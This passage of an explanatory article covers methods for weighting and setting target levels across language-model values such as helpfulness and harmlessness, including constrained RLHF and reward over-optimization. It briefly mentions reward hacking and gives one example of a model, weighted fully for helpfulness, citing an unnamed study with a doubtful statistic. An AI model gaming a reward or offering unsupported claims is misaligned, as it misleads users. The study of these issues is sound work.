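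A tendency towards equal weights would explain the splitting effect. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007) models people as starting from equal weights and then adjusting them too little. Somebody who never adjusted would give an objective 50% of the weight when it is one of two items, but 67% when it is split into four of six items. The evidence for this tendency is mixed. Marttunen and colleagues say it comes mainly from experiments in which people divided up resources or estimated probabilities, and they found no evidence of the tendency in 61 real environmental and energy decisions. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen add that averages over many people move towards equal weights even if no individual's weights are equal, so one can't infer a personal bias from a group average.

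### Five methods, one person

The methods would be interchangeable if they all gave the same person the same weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, tested this over the internet with 407 people, most of them students. Each participant named three jobs they might realistically take, chose two to five criteria for comparing them, then weighted the criteria using five methods in random order: direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, the trade-off method and AHP. All five methods put the same job first for 69% of the participants and gave the same full ranking for 56%.

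The table gives the average ratio between the two largest weights, as a range over four groups of participants. The last column applies these ratios to the running example, assuming that the developer ranks the change in helpfulness first.

| Method | Largest weight ÷ second largest | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|
| AHP, scale from 1 to 9 | 3.8–3.9 | A |
| AHP, balanced scale | 2.2–2.4 | A |
| SMART | 1.5–1.8 | B |
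| Trade-off | 1.4–1.6 | B |
| Direct rating | 1.3–1.6 | B |
| Swing | 1.2–1.5 | B |

AHP stands out mainly because of its scale. Participants could choose verbal labels, and the balanced scale gave the same labels smaller numbers, so "strongly more important" meant 2.33 instead of 5. People used the labels about equally often on either scale, which suggests that they paid little attention to the numbers. Many also used only multiples of ten (62% in swing weighting and 44% in SMART). Pöyhönen concludes that people often use the numbers only to express a ranking. If so, much of the precision in a weight such as 0.56 comes from the procedure rather than the person.

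The trade-off method has the clearest meaning, but people found it hard. Of 373 participants, 35 gave an answer that implied a weight of zero for a criterion they had chosen themselves. Only 36 gave perfectly consistent answers, and all of them rated everything as equally important.

The weights people give also depend on the number a method starts from. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) describes a person who ranks four attributes in the same order under two methods. The person gives 10, 20, 35 and 70 points in SMART, which starts from 10, and 100, 80, 70 and 50 points in swing weighting, which starts from 100. The most important attribute gets a weight of 0.52 under SMART and 0.33 under swing weighting. Rezaei and colleagues then had 146 university students in Tehran weight the attributes of buses, taxis and the metro. As the researchers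 had predicted, SMART gave more weight than swing weighting to the most important attributes and less to the least important.

Rezaei and colleagues recommend the best–worst method, in which people compare the most important attribute with all the others and then compare all the others with the least important. The effects of the two opposite starting points are supposed to cancel out. The method spread the weights further apart, which the researchers count as an improvement because an earlier experiment with known right answers had found SMART and swing weights too close together. But the wider spread could come from the method's 1-to-9 scale, since AHP weights are also far apart when people use that scale. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that a choice of transport has no true weights to check against.

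### What helps

The best-supported remedy is to show people the ranges and have them compare specific changes, as swing weighting and the trade-off method do. Monat prefers to fix the ends of each scale by experience, so that 0 is a terrible price and 10 an excellent one whatever cars are on the list. In a test with 42 students and staff, everyone using Monat's scales ranked a car above a slightly cheaper but inferior one, while swing weights gave six of them the opposite ranking. However, Monat designed the test to expose the weakness of the usual scales, and the six may really have wanted to save \$100. A developer could still use this approach by choosing two example replies to mark the ends of the harmlessness scale, so that the weights keep their meaning when the list of policies changes.

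Warning people about the splitting effect isn't enough. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training with local residents and students who were weighing up the regulation of a lake and river system. Marttunen and colleagues cite this study as one of two in which the effect appeared despite instructions to avoid it. Pöyhönen reports that learning more about the method reduced such biases, but the groups were small and the results preliminary. Some analysts instead hide the details until people have weighted the main objectives.

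Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend using more than one method and asking more questions than the calculation needs, so that contradictions come to light. People can also give a range instead of a single number. In the running example, B is the best policy as long as the full change in helpfulness is worth between 1.06 and 2.1 times the full change in harmlessness. A developer who is sure of that much can stop there, because a more exact weight would lead to the same choice. Anyone less sure has learned which question to think about. (Developers can also revise the weights once they see what a model trained on them does.)

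### Weights inferred from choices

Developers of language models already have large collections of people's choices between replies, and they can estimate weights from these without asking anybody for a number. Suppose each reply has a separate score $r_i$ for each value. The Bradley–Terry–Luce formula then becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i w_i\,(r_i(y_1) - r_i(y_2))}}$$

and the developer looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. If people are evenly split between a reply that is 10 points more helpful and one that is 13 points more harmless, a point of harmlessness is worth 10/13, or 0.77, points of helpfulness. Changing the units does no damage. If the judge grades harmlessness out of 10, the fitted weight simply becomes ten times as large.

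The older experiments give some reason to prefer this approach. Von Nitzsch and Weber found less range bias when they derived weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly. Weber and colleagues found a somewhat smaller splitting effect when they derived weights from judgments of whole options. But the data must contain real conflicts, because many different weights will fit equally well if the more helpful reply is nearly always the more harmless one too. Fitting one set of weights to everybody's choices also hides disagreement between people. And a weight, like a target level, can't account for anything the score fails to detect.

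### A different set of weights for every prompt

The right balance may depend on the prompt, and users can hardly be expected to specify it each time. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small network that reads the prompt and outputs a set of weights. To get examples for it to learn from, they take replies that people preferred, score each with several reward models, and turn the scores into weights:

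$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k(x,\,y^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j(x,\,y^+)/\tau}}$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred reply to prompt $x$, $r_k$ is its score on value $k$, and $\tau$ sets how far apart the weights are. The reasoning is that people prefer a reply because it balances the values well, so its scores should reflect the balance they wanted.

This inference has a serious gap because the formula ignores the rejected reply. Suppose the preferred reply scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. With $\tau = 1$, the formula gives helpfulness a weight of 0.88. But if the rejected reply scored 3 and −1, the person gave up a point of helpfulness to gain a point of harmlessness, which suggests that harmlessness mattered at least as much. The zero point of a reward model's scores is also arbitrary. Adding 2 to every harmlessness score would change the weights from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.5 each, even though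 nobody's preferences changed.

The method nevertheless produced better results than fixed equal weights. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with four reward models, for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o compares a model's replies with reference replies, the win rate was 47.3% with weights chosen for each prompt and 41.4% with equal weights. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, the rates were 63.5% and 44.2%. However, equal weights are a weak baseline on Arena-Hard, since ordinary training on a single reward reached 55.3%. The experiments also did not test the best fixed weights, so part of the gain may come from a better overall balance rather than from adapting to each prompt.

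The paper also offers a proof that adaptive weights are better. The proof assumes that every prompt has true optimal weights and measures how far each model falls short of the best model for those weights. As stated, the theorem gives a lower bound on this gap for each method, and the bound for adaptive weights shrinks towards zero as the training data grow. This doesn't show that the gap itself shrinks. It also doesn't settle the point in doubt, which is whether the true weights can be inferred from the scores of preferred replies.

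*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, casts further doubt on weights taken straight from reward scores. Its method trains the weight network and the language model together. The network outputs weights for a prompt, the model writes replies with those weights as an extra input, and reward models score the replies. The model then learns to imitate the better ones. Finally, the network adjusts the weights it outputs, both towards those that make these replies more probable and towards those given by the formula above.

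The researchers got worse results using only the weights from the formula than using random weights. Random weights may have an advantage here, because the tests cover a range of weights and random ones give the model practice with all of them. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that high scores reveal the right balance. Letting the network adapt worked better, but Xu and colleagues explain that this favours weights that are "easy" for the current model to use. A weight on harmlessness could therefore fall because the model handles another balance more easily, even if what people want hasn't changed.

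One of their examples shows how much a score can differ from what a user would want. Someone asked whether travelling musicians are usually unfaithful. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model agreed that they are more likely to have affairs and cited an unnamed study that found the rate to be twice as high. With all the weight on harmlessness, it called the idea an exaggeration. The weights changed the reply, but a user who asked for maximum helpfulness would presumably not have wanted a doubtful statistic.

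Both papers evaluate the weights by scoring the resulting replies with reward models or GPT-4o, and neither reports asking people whether the weights were right. A fairer test would use pairs of replies that the learned weights rank one way and a single fixed set of weights, fitted to people's choices, ranks the other way. If people mostly preferred the replies that the learned weights rank higher, on prompts the network had not seen, that would be evidence that the network had learned what they want and not only what raises a score.

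## Choosing the target levels

Target levels require less of a developer than weights do, because the developer doesn't have to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. But the developer still has to choose a number that counts as "enough" for each value, on a scale that may have an arbitrary zero. If the targets are too high, there may be no policy that meets them all. If they are too low, a method that stops once it meets them may return a policy that is worse than another on every value.

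### From acceptable replies to a number

It helps to know first which levels would make a difference. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) defines two limits for each value: the best score that any available policy reaches and the worst score among the undominated policies. In the table of six policies, helpfulness runs from 40 to 90 and harmlessness from 40 to 92. A harmlessness target of 35 would rule out nothing, and one of 95 would rule out everything.

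A developer can estimate the best score on each value by training one policy for that value alone. With two values, these policies also give the worst scores on the Pareto front, since the most helpful policy on the front is also the least harmless. With three or more, the worst score on the front may belong to a compromise policy that none of these training runs produced, so the estimate of the worst score may be too high.

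These limits don't show which scores are acceptable, and only people can judge that. The developer can collect replies from across the range, hide the scores, and ask people whether they would accept each reply. Suppose they accept 70% of the replies that score about 50 for harmlessness, 85% of those at 60, 95% at 68 and 97% at 80. A developer who wants people to accept 95% of replies would set the level at 68, since raising it to 80 would add only two percentage points. That level is approximate, because if people judged 100 replies at each score, an observed 95% is compatible with a true rate from 89% to 98%. The level also applies to single replies, so a policy whose replies average 68 will give many that fall below it.

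The developer then decides what kind of target each value needs. A floor suits a value like harmlessness, where only too little is a problem. A ceiling suits length or cost. Some values need a range, such as 40 to 150 words for a reply that should be neither curt nor rambling. In goal programming notation, only the shortfall $n_i$ counts for a floor, and only the excess $p_i$ counts for a ceiling. For a range, both the shortfall from the lower end and the excess over the upper end count. A ceiling can also make sense for something the developer wants more of, if its score is reliable only up to a point.

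One target per value may still be too few. If the harmlessness target is 68, a score of 67 could be a mild disappointment or a reason to cancel the release. *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support* (Ogryczak and Lahoda, 1992) describes methods that use two levels, one desired and one required. The developer rejects any result below the required level, called the reservation level. If the developer would rather keep the current model than release a worse one, the current model's scores are natural reservation levels. A fairly tolerant developer might require at least 50 for helpfulness and 55 for harmlessness, and hope for 80 and 75. These requirements rule out A and E but don't determine how to choose among the rest.

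### Where a higher score stops helping

Human judgements can also show where a higher score stops meaning better replies. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls this the proxy point, because a score is only a proxy for what people want. The researchers had GPT-2, a very small model by today's standards, write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the original line, and the other measured whether the new line had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. Instead of human ratings, the researchers used an average of several other measures of the text's quality and variety.

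They first trained models on one reward at a time, without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Both times the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then fitted a smooth surface to all the results, with the two rewards as its axes and the evaluation score as its height. The surface's highest point differed from the one suggested by the two separate peaks, and models trained towards it did better than models trained towards those peaks.

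The points can differ because training on one reward also moves the other. Imagine two scores, $x$ and $y$, and a true quality of

$$Q = -(x-6)^2 - (y-4)^2$$

which is highest at $x = 6$ and $y = 4$. If training on $x$ alone raises $y$ half as fast, so that $y = x/2$, quality peaks at $x = 6.4$. If training on $y$ alone raises $x$ half as fast, it peaks at $y = 5.6$. A developer who put the two results together would aim for (6.4, 5.6) and overshoot on both scores, with a quality of −2.72 instead of 0. Anyone who adds a reward or replaces one therefore has to measure the other levels again.

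Moskovitz and colleagues also tested targets 10% lower and 10% higher. Lower targets gave faster progress at first but a worse final result. Higher targets did worse too, because the model pushed both rewards past the point where they were useful. The kind of target also mattered. The researchers trained some models to reach the proxy points while staying as close as possible to the original model, treating the points as either floors or exact targets. Both versions beat the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. Exact targets did slightly better than floors, perhaps because the intent score drifted above its proxy point when that point was only a floor. Using the points as ceilings, and maximizing a weighted sum below them, worked less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

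This approach depends on an evaluation that is better than the rewards, and here the evaluation was itself a formula. The highest point on the fitted surface was also only a prediction, since none of the runs used to fit the surface had reached it. Finding that point took ten training runs. A variant that adjusted the targets during a single run of twice the usual length also did well, but Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the region of attainable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good answer.

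In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the exact-target version on a 7-billion-parameter model with a single learned reward model, and used a larger reward model in place of people. They located the turning point in several runs and used the most cautious estimate. Training kept the smaller reward model's score near the target, but the larger model's score kept changing. The researchers infer that the smaller model's score may not be enough to tell when over-optimization begins.

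Policies with the same average score can differ in quality. In three training runs, Dai and colleagues compared new replies with the original model's replies to the same prompts. Two reward models, one smaller than the other, agreed on the better reply in 72% to 76% of pairs when the wording resembled the smaller one's training data, but in only 58% to 62% when it did not. As training leads a model towards unfamiliar replies, a target level that people once judged acceptable can stop corresponding to acceptable replies.

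However, the experiment is not a decisive test of proxy points. In theory, only one policy reaches a given average score while staying as close as possible to the reference model. If quality kept changing at a constant score, training had probably not settled on that policy, and Dai and colleagues report that the method was unstable. They had also changed how the method adjusts its multiplier, and they were comparing it with their own method. They used only one reward, so they could not check whether one proxy point depends on another.

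Developers can also watch for signs of over-optimization and stop training when they appear. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists this approach alongside limits on the reward itself. Whichever method developers use, they need to check the finished model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

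### How people answer when asked for a level

Advocates of target levels have long argued that they suit the way people think. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objective Levels in Group Assessment of Solutions*, cites "strong evidence" that people think in goals or desirable levels rather than utilities. Ceyhan says levels are often easier to interpret than weights, but warns that non-experts can find them unintuitive. Even when people find levels easy to state, their answers may be unreliable. No experiment seems to have asked the same people for both levels and weights and compared how stable their answers were, so the evidence is indirect.

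The weights people give depend on how they are asked for them. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) used the trade-off method with 336 people, who compared apartments with three attributes. The weights shifted depending on whether the other attributes were compared with the most important one or the least important one. Making both comparisons reduced the bias.

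Levels have the same weakness. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated the length of the Mississippi. Those who had first read that it was more than 200 miles long guessed about 700 miles on average, while those who had read that it was less than 20,000 guessed about 10,000. An earlier study by Sun and others is closer to the task of setting a target. People had to name the level of an attribute that lies halfway in value between two other levels, and their answers depended on the analyst's starting point. A developer who knows that the current model scores 62 for harmlessness may likewise set a target close to 62.

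In *The effects of anchoring in interactive MCDM solution methods*, Buchanan and Corner (1997) compared two ways of searching for a solution to a production scheduling problem with three objectives. In the Zionts–Wallenius method, people start from a given solution and choose directions of improvement until none appeals to them. In free search, they explore the solutions without a fixed starting point. The starting point influenced people's final choices in the Zionts–Wallenius method but had no significant effect in free search. This is a reason to let people explore the solutions before they commit to a target level. It is only weak evidence for levels over weights, because the two methods differ in several ways and a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

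Redesigning the task seems to help more than warning people. According to Sun and colleagues, incentives for accuracy and lessons about anchoring often have limited effects, while changes to the procedure have worked more consistently. A developer could hide the current model's scores and have one group read replies from the worst upwards while another reads from the best downwards. If the groups draw the line in different places, the gap shows how much the starting point matters. (Someone who wants a particular answer can exploit the same effect on purpose.)

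### When the targets are too low

Suppose the tolerant developer enters only the reservation levels, 50 and 55, as targets. Policies B, C, D and F all reach both, so each has a shortfall of zero, and goal programming may return F even though F is dominated. If the method counts deviations in both directions, it selects F, whose scores differ from the targets by 10 points in total, compared with 31 for C. Goal programming can therefore give people what they asked for when they could have had something better, which Ogryczak and Lahoda consider its most serious weakness.

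An ambitious target for one value doesn't make up for a lax target for another. Ogryczak and Lahoda give an example with two costs, in which the undominated options lie on a line from costs of 1 and 2 to costs of 2 and 1. With targets of 0 and 3, goal programming can return costs of 1 and 3, although costs of 1 and 2 are available. No option meets the first target, but a cost of 3 already meets the second, so the method doesn't favor lowering that cost to 2.

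Deleting the dominated policies first still leaves B, C and D tied, and during training there is no list to delete them from. Another repair, which Milan Zeleny proposed in 1976, is to set the targets so far out of reach that getting closer to them always means improving. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, objects that goals lose their appeal if people can only set unrealistic ones. His own repair accepts any targets and keeps improving on them once a policy has met them. It uses an achievement function, which adds the smallest surplus over target to a small multiple of the total surplus:

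$$A(\pi) = \min_i \lambda_i\big(R_i(\pi) - t_i\big) + \varepsilon \sum_i \lambda_i\big(R_i(\pi) - t_i\big)$$

$R_i(\pi)$ is the policy's score on value $i$, and $t_i$ is the target for that score. The factors $\lambda_i$ put the scores into comparable units, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The table uses targets of 50 and 55, with every $\lambda_i$ equal to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A negative surplus means the score is below its target.

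| Policy | Helpfulness surplus | Harmlessness surplus | Smallest surplus | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −15 | −15 | −14.75 |
| B | 30 | 7 | 7 | 7.37 |
| C | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15.31 |
| D | 10 | 29 | 10 | 10.39 |
| E | −10 | 37 | −10 | −9.73 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.10 |

The function selects C, which no weights select. C's smallest surplus is 15 points, so the developer could have raised both targets by that much, to 65 and 70, and C would still have met them. The developer can select any undominated policy by choosing suitable targets. For example, targets of 75 and 60 select B.

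The total surplus breaks ties. A policy with scores of 60 and 65 would have the same smallest surplus as D, although D is much more harmless. D ranks higher because its total surplus is 39, while the other policy's is 20. But $\varepsilon$ has to stay small. If it exceeds 0.625, D overtakes C, and the function starts to behave like the equally weighted sum.

Even a small $\varepsilon$ lets a large surplus on one target make up for a small miss on another. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a policy that misses one target by 0.1 and beats the other by 50 scores about 0.4, while a policy that exactly meets both scores 0. Wierzbicki sees this as an advantage, because people don't usually mind a tiny loss on one objective if others improve considerably. Developers who do mind can use Ogryczak and Lahoda's version, which maximizes the smallest surplus first and uses the total only to break ties. It always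 selects an undominated policy, since the smallest surplus of any policy that dominated it would be at least as large, and the total would be larger. It also meets every target whenever some policy can.

Units still matter, as they do for weights. If the judge graded harmlessness out of 10, C's harmlessness surplus would be 1.5 and D's would be 2.9. Without a correction, these would be their smallest surpluses, and D would win. The factors $\lambda_i$ make this correction, and analysts usually have them calculated automatically. A developer who has set both a refused and a hoped-for level can also divide each surplus by the distance between the two levels, which gives the same result in any units. On their weaker values, C is 53% of the way from the refused level to the hoped-for one, B is 35% and D is 33%.

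### Whether this is maximization after all

An achievement function keeps rewarding improvement after a target is met. Ogryczak and Lahoda explain how this differs from goal programming, which gives every deviation a weight of zero or more, so going past a target can never count as a gain. The achievement function in effect gives such deviations a negative weight, so they do count as gains. Ogryczak and Lahoda call this a "crucial change" in the philosophy of goal programming. Wierzbicki compares the program to a perfect staff working for a manager. On Simon's model, as Wierzbicki describes it, a staff would stop working once it had met the manager's targets, whereas the perfect staff carries on and brings back something better. Wierzbicki calls this quasi-satisficing.

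The program is therefore a maximizer. Armstrong's satisficer could hand control to a maximizer of the smallest margin, and the program closely resembles that maximizer. It loses any safety that comes from stopping at the target, but it keeps the limit on compensation.

Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980), in *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, further defend the method by saying that it produces a series of undominated options as the user suggests different levels, and doesn't necessarily look for the optimum of any utility function. This is a fair description when a person tries several targets and compares the results, but for a developer who sets the levels once and trains a model on them, the achievement function is a fixed utility function with an unusual shape.

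How much this matters depends on the scores and on how hard the developer optimizes them. Picking the best of six finished policies optimizes the scores only weakly, whereas training a model on the achievement function would keep raising them, possibly far beyond their proxy points. To prevent this, the developer can cap each score at its proxy point before calculating the surplus. If the proxy points were 60 for helpfulness and 65 for harmlessness, C and D would tie with a surplus of 10 on each value, and B would follow with a smallest surplus of 7. The function could then again return a policy with lower scores than another, but only where the difference in scores is no evidence of a difference in quality.

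## What to do when the targets cannot all be met

Ambitious targets can easily exceed what any policy can deliver. Suppose a developer wants 80 for helpfulness and 80 for harmlessness. No single policy in the table reaches both. If the targets apply to averages, the developer would also need to check mixtures of policies, because an equal mixture of B and D reaches 70 on both values even though no single policy does.

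### A test for impossible targets

Weights provide a way to test whether both targets can be met. If both values have a weight of 1, each policy's total is the sum of its two scores. D has the highest total, 144. A mixture's total is an average of its policies' totals, so no mixture can exceed 144. Meeting both targets would require a total of at least 160, so no policy or mixture can meet both.

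The same argument works for any targets $t_i$ and any weights $w_i$ that are zero or more. No mixture of policies meets the targets if

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i w_i R_i(\pi) \;<\; \sum_i w_i t_i$$

Conversely, if no mixture of the listed policies meets the targets, some set of weights proves it. This is because the scores of all mixtures form a convex region (one without dents or holes), which a straight line or flat surface can separate from the scores that meet every target. The condition in Blackwell's theorem, as Paxton states it, extends this test to a player who faces an opponent.

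The weights can also be used to measure how far the targets are out of reach. Among weights that add up to one, the gap between the targets' weighted total and the best available total is widest at 0.52 for helpfulness and 0.48 for harmlessness, where B and D tie. The targets total 80 at those weights and the best available total is 71.4, so the developer would have to lower both targets by 8.6 to make them achievable. Using B for four sevenths of conversations and D for the rest scores 71.4 on each value.

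An agent that takes many steps has far too many policies to list. Dima and colleagues prove that every combination of expected totals such an agent can achieve is a mixture of combinations achieved by non-random policies. For each set of weights, a planner therefore only needs to find the best non-random policy, which is an ordinary planning problem.

A developer has to search for a language model's highest total by training, and training may not find it, so a disappointing total is evidence that the targets conflict but not proof. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video game character to reach a goal while following rules, such as staying out of lava 99% of the time. With three rules, they tried 343 combinations of weights, and none produced a character that followed the rules and did its task well. But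 when they adjusted the weights during training and added a target of reaching the goal in 99% of attempts, the character reached the goal while following five rules.

### A conflict that arithmetic can prove

Some conflicts are visible before anyone trains a model. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three fairness requirements for scores that estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The first, calibration, requires a score to match the actual rate in each of two groups, so 30% of the people who score 0.3 in either group should later be rearrested. The other two, called balance requirements, are that people who will be rearrested have the same average score in both groups, and that people who won't be rearrested do too.

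Let $b$ be the share of a group that is later rearrested, $y$ the average score of those people, and $x$ the average score of everyone else in the group. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to $b$:

$$b\,y + (1-b)\,x = b, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{b}{1-b}\,(1-y)$$

Balance requires $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. If $b$ differs between the groups, this is possible only when $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, meaning the scores predict perfectly. All three requirements can therefore be met at the same time only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of rearrest.

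Suppose the rearrest rates in the two groups are 50% and 20%, and people who will be rearrested have an average score of 0.7 in both. If the scores are calibrated, people who will not be rearrested must average 0.3 in the first group and 0.075 in the second. More data or a better algorithm can shrink this gap, but only perfect prediction removes it. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that even approximately meeting all three requirements takes nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates.

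The theorem explains a public dispute about COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Its critics showed that it violated balance between Black and white defendants, and its defenders replied that it was calibrated. Both claims could be true. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately do not recommend which requirement to relax.

### How training responds to impossible targets

If nobody notices a conflict, training goes ahead anyway. A common method starts with some multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each target and updates it after every round:

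$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(t_i - R_i(\pi))\big)$$

Each multiplier rises while its score is below target and falls while the score is above it, at a speed set by $\eta$. With targets of 80 and 80, the differences $t_i - R_i(\pi)$ always add up to at least 160 − 144 = 16, because no policy's two scores total more than 144. The sum of the two multipliers therefore grows by at least $16\eta$ every round for as long as training continues. With $\eta = 0.01$, it is at least 160 after 1,000 rounds. If the developer also wanted to maximize another value with a weight of 1, that value would by then have less than 1% of the total weight.

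If each round picks the best policy for the current multipliers, training ends up alternating between B and D. The finished model is whichever of the two was current when training stopped. A developer who doesn't compare the final scores with the targets may never learn that the model is a compromise.

Very large multipliers can also wreck the training. Roy and colleagues required their game character never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier grew until performance collapsed, and performance did not recover when they replaced the requirement with a feasible one. Training stayed stable when they rescaled the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main task always added to one. This is a sensible precaution, but it removes the most obvious symptom of an impossible target.

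A multiplier that keeps climbing while its target remains unmet is a much better reason to suspect a conflict between targets than one that only goes up and down, which can happen even when all the targets can be met. Li and colleagues show that the standard updates can circle around a solution without settling on it. They prove that their own method settles near the solution, but their proof does not cover targets that are out of reach.

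Developers can also apply a limit when the system picks a reply. *Safety Game* (2025) chooses among candidate replies under a cap on risk, with a safe reply as a fallback. If the most useful choice is too risky, the best permitted one lies exactly on the cap. A tiny change in an estimated risk can then rule it out, and the user gets the fallback instead. The paper also tests a penalty that increases gradually around the cap, which makes the choice less sensitive to errors in the risk estimates but no longer guarantees that the risk stays within the cap.

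### Choosing a compromise

Goal programming has three standard ways to choose when the targets conflict. With $n_i$ for the shortfall on value $i$, as before, and $w_i$ for its weight, the developer can minimize the total shortfall or the largest one:

$$\min_\pi \sum_i w_i n_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\pi \max_i\, w_i n_i$$

Alternatively, the developer can rank the values, minimize the shortfall on the first, and use the second only to choose among policies that tie. The table shows the shortfalls from a target of 80 on each value.

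| Policy | Helpfulness shortfall | Harmlessness shortfall | Total | Largest | Total, harmlessness counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| B | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| C | 14 | 10 | 24 | 14 | 34 |
| D | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| E | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| F | 25 | 20 | 45 | 25 | 65 |

Minimizing the total shortfall selects B, and minimizing the largest shortfall selects C. Putting harmlessness first selects D, because only D and E meet the harmlessness target and D is the more helpful of the two. Counting harmlessness shortfalls double also changes the option with the smallest total from B to D, as would any factor above 1.11.

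Targets that cannot all be met again require a choice of weights. If the targets lie above every available score, say at 95 and 95, each policy's total weighted shortfall is a fixed number minus its weighted sum of scores. Minimizing the shortfall is then the same as maximizing the weighted sum.

In this example, the largest-shortfall rule is less sensitive to the weights. It selects C as long as a point of harmlessness counts for between 0.78 and 2 points of helpfulness. But the rule works badly when every policy misses one target by a wide margin. Suppose the developer adds a target for brevity that every policy misses by 30 points. B, C, D and F then all have a largest shortfall of 30, so the rule no longer prefers C to F, even though F is worse on both of the other values. Breaking ties by the second-largest shortfall would fix this.

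The choice of units affects both rules, as it does weighted sums. If harmlessness were graded out of 10, the rule that picks the smallest maximum shortfall would select B instead of C. Expressing each shortfall as a percentage of its target doesn't solve this for reward models, because their scores have an arbitrary zero. Adding 100 to every helpfulness score and to the helpfulness target changes nothing about the policies, but D's helpfulness shortfall drops from 25% to 11%, and both rules then select D.

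Dividing by the range of available scores avoids that problem, but the choice then depends on which policies are on the list, as it can with weights. Deleting A and F changes the policy with the smallest total from B to D, even though no rule would have chosen A or F.

It is safer to ask people directly how large a shortfall on one value would be as bad as a given shortfall on another. Their answer is an exchange rate, and it is as hard to obtain as any other, but the developer needs it only for the shortfalls that occur. To choose between B and D, the developer only needs to know whether falling 18 points short of the harmlessness target is worse than falling 20 points short of the helpfulness target.

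A strict ranking is attractive because it needs no exchange rate, but it can sacrifice a lot of one value for a little of another. If the developer puts harmlessness first and raises its target from 80 to 85, D misses the target by one point. The choice moves to E, and helpfulness falls from 60 to 40. One point may be well within the judge's error, and ignoring shortfalls of up to, say, 2 points would keep D. Without a tolerance like this, a strict ranking is suitable only if the developer would give up any amount of the second value for the slightest gain on the first.

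### Lowering targets according to what they cost

The developer can also let the training procedure lower the targets. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, treat the stated levels as a starting point and charge a price for every departure from them. With $J(\pi)$ for whatever the developer wants to maximize, $u_i$ for the amount by which target $i$ comes down, and a quadratic price, the problem becomes

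$$\max_{\pi,\; u \geq 0}\; J(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i u_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad R_i(\pi) \geq t_i - u_i$$

Lowering a target a little further gains $\lambda_i$ per point, since the multiplier measures what the target costs, and adds $\beta u_i$ to the price. The two balance when

$$u_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\beta}$$

A target that harms the main objective three times as much as another is therefore lowered three times as far. Any set of targets becomes feasible if they are lowered enough, so a solution always exists. The multipliers stop growing once they reach $\beta$ times the remaining shortfall. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) compares this to weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's parameters small by continually shrinking them.

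The method also lowers targets that the model could have met. In the earlier case of a direct and a cautious reply, a floor of 0.6 on average harmlessness was feasible and had a multiplier of 1.41. With $\beta = 10$, the floor drops to 0.5, where the multiplier is 1 and the reduction is 1/10. With $\beta = 100$, it drops only to 0.59. Hounie and colleagues intend this, since meeting a feasible target can require giving up too much elsewhere, but a developer who regards the floor as a firm requirement would neither expect nor want it to be lowered.

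*Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) leaves out $J$ and minimizes only the squared reductions, so the targets change only if they conflict. With targets of 80 and 80, the sum of squares is 296 for C, 324 for B and 400 for D, so the method chooses C. In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023) extend the original method to agents that act over time. They point out that developers often cannot check in advance whether targets are feasible, for instance because a real robot's safety limits differ from those in its simulator.

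These methods calculate how far to relax each target, but the developer still sets the penalty for relaxing it through $\beta$. Hounie and colleagues show that making the penalty linear rather than quadratic is equivalent to using ordinary fixed weights, as long as no target is exceeded. With a quadratic penalty, the weight on a value grows with its shortfall. If every value has the same $\beta$, the method makes the largest concession on the target that conflicts most with the main objective. For a chatbot trained mainly to be helpful, that could well be harmlessness. A developer who doesn't want this has to penalize shortfalls in harmlessness more heavily.

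### Conflicts on a single prompt

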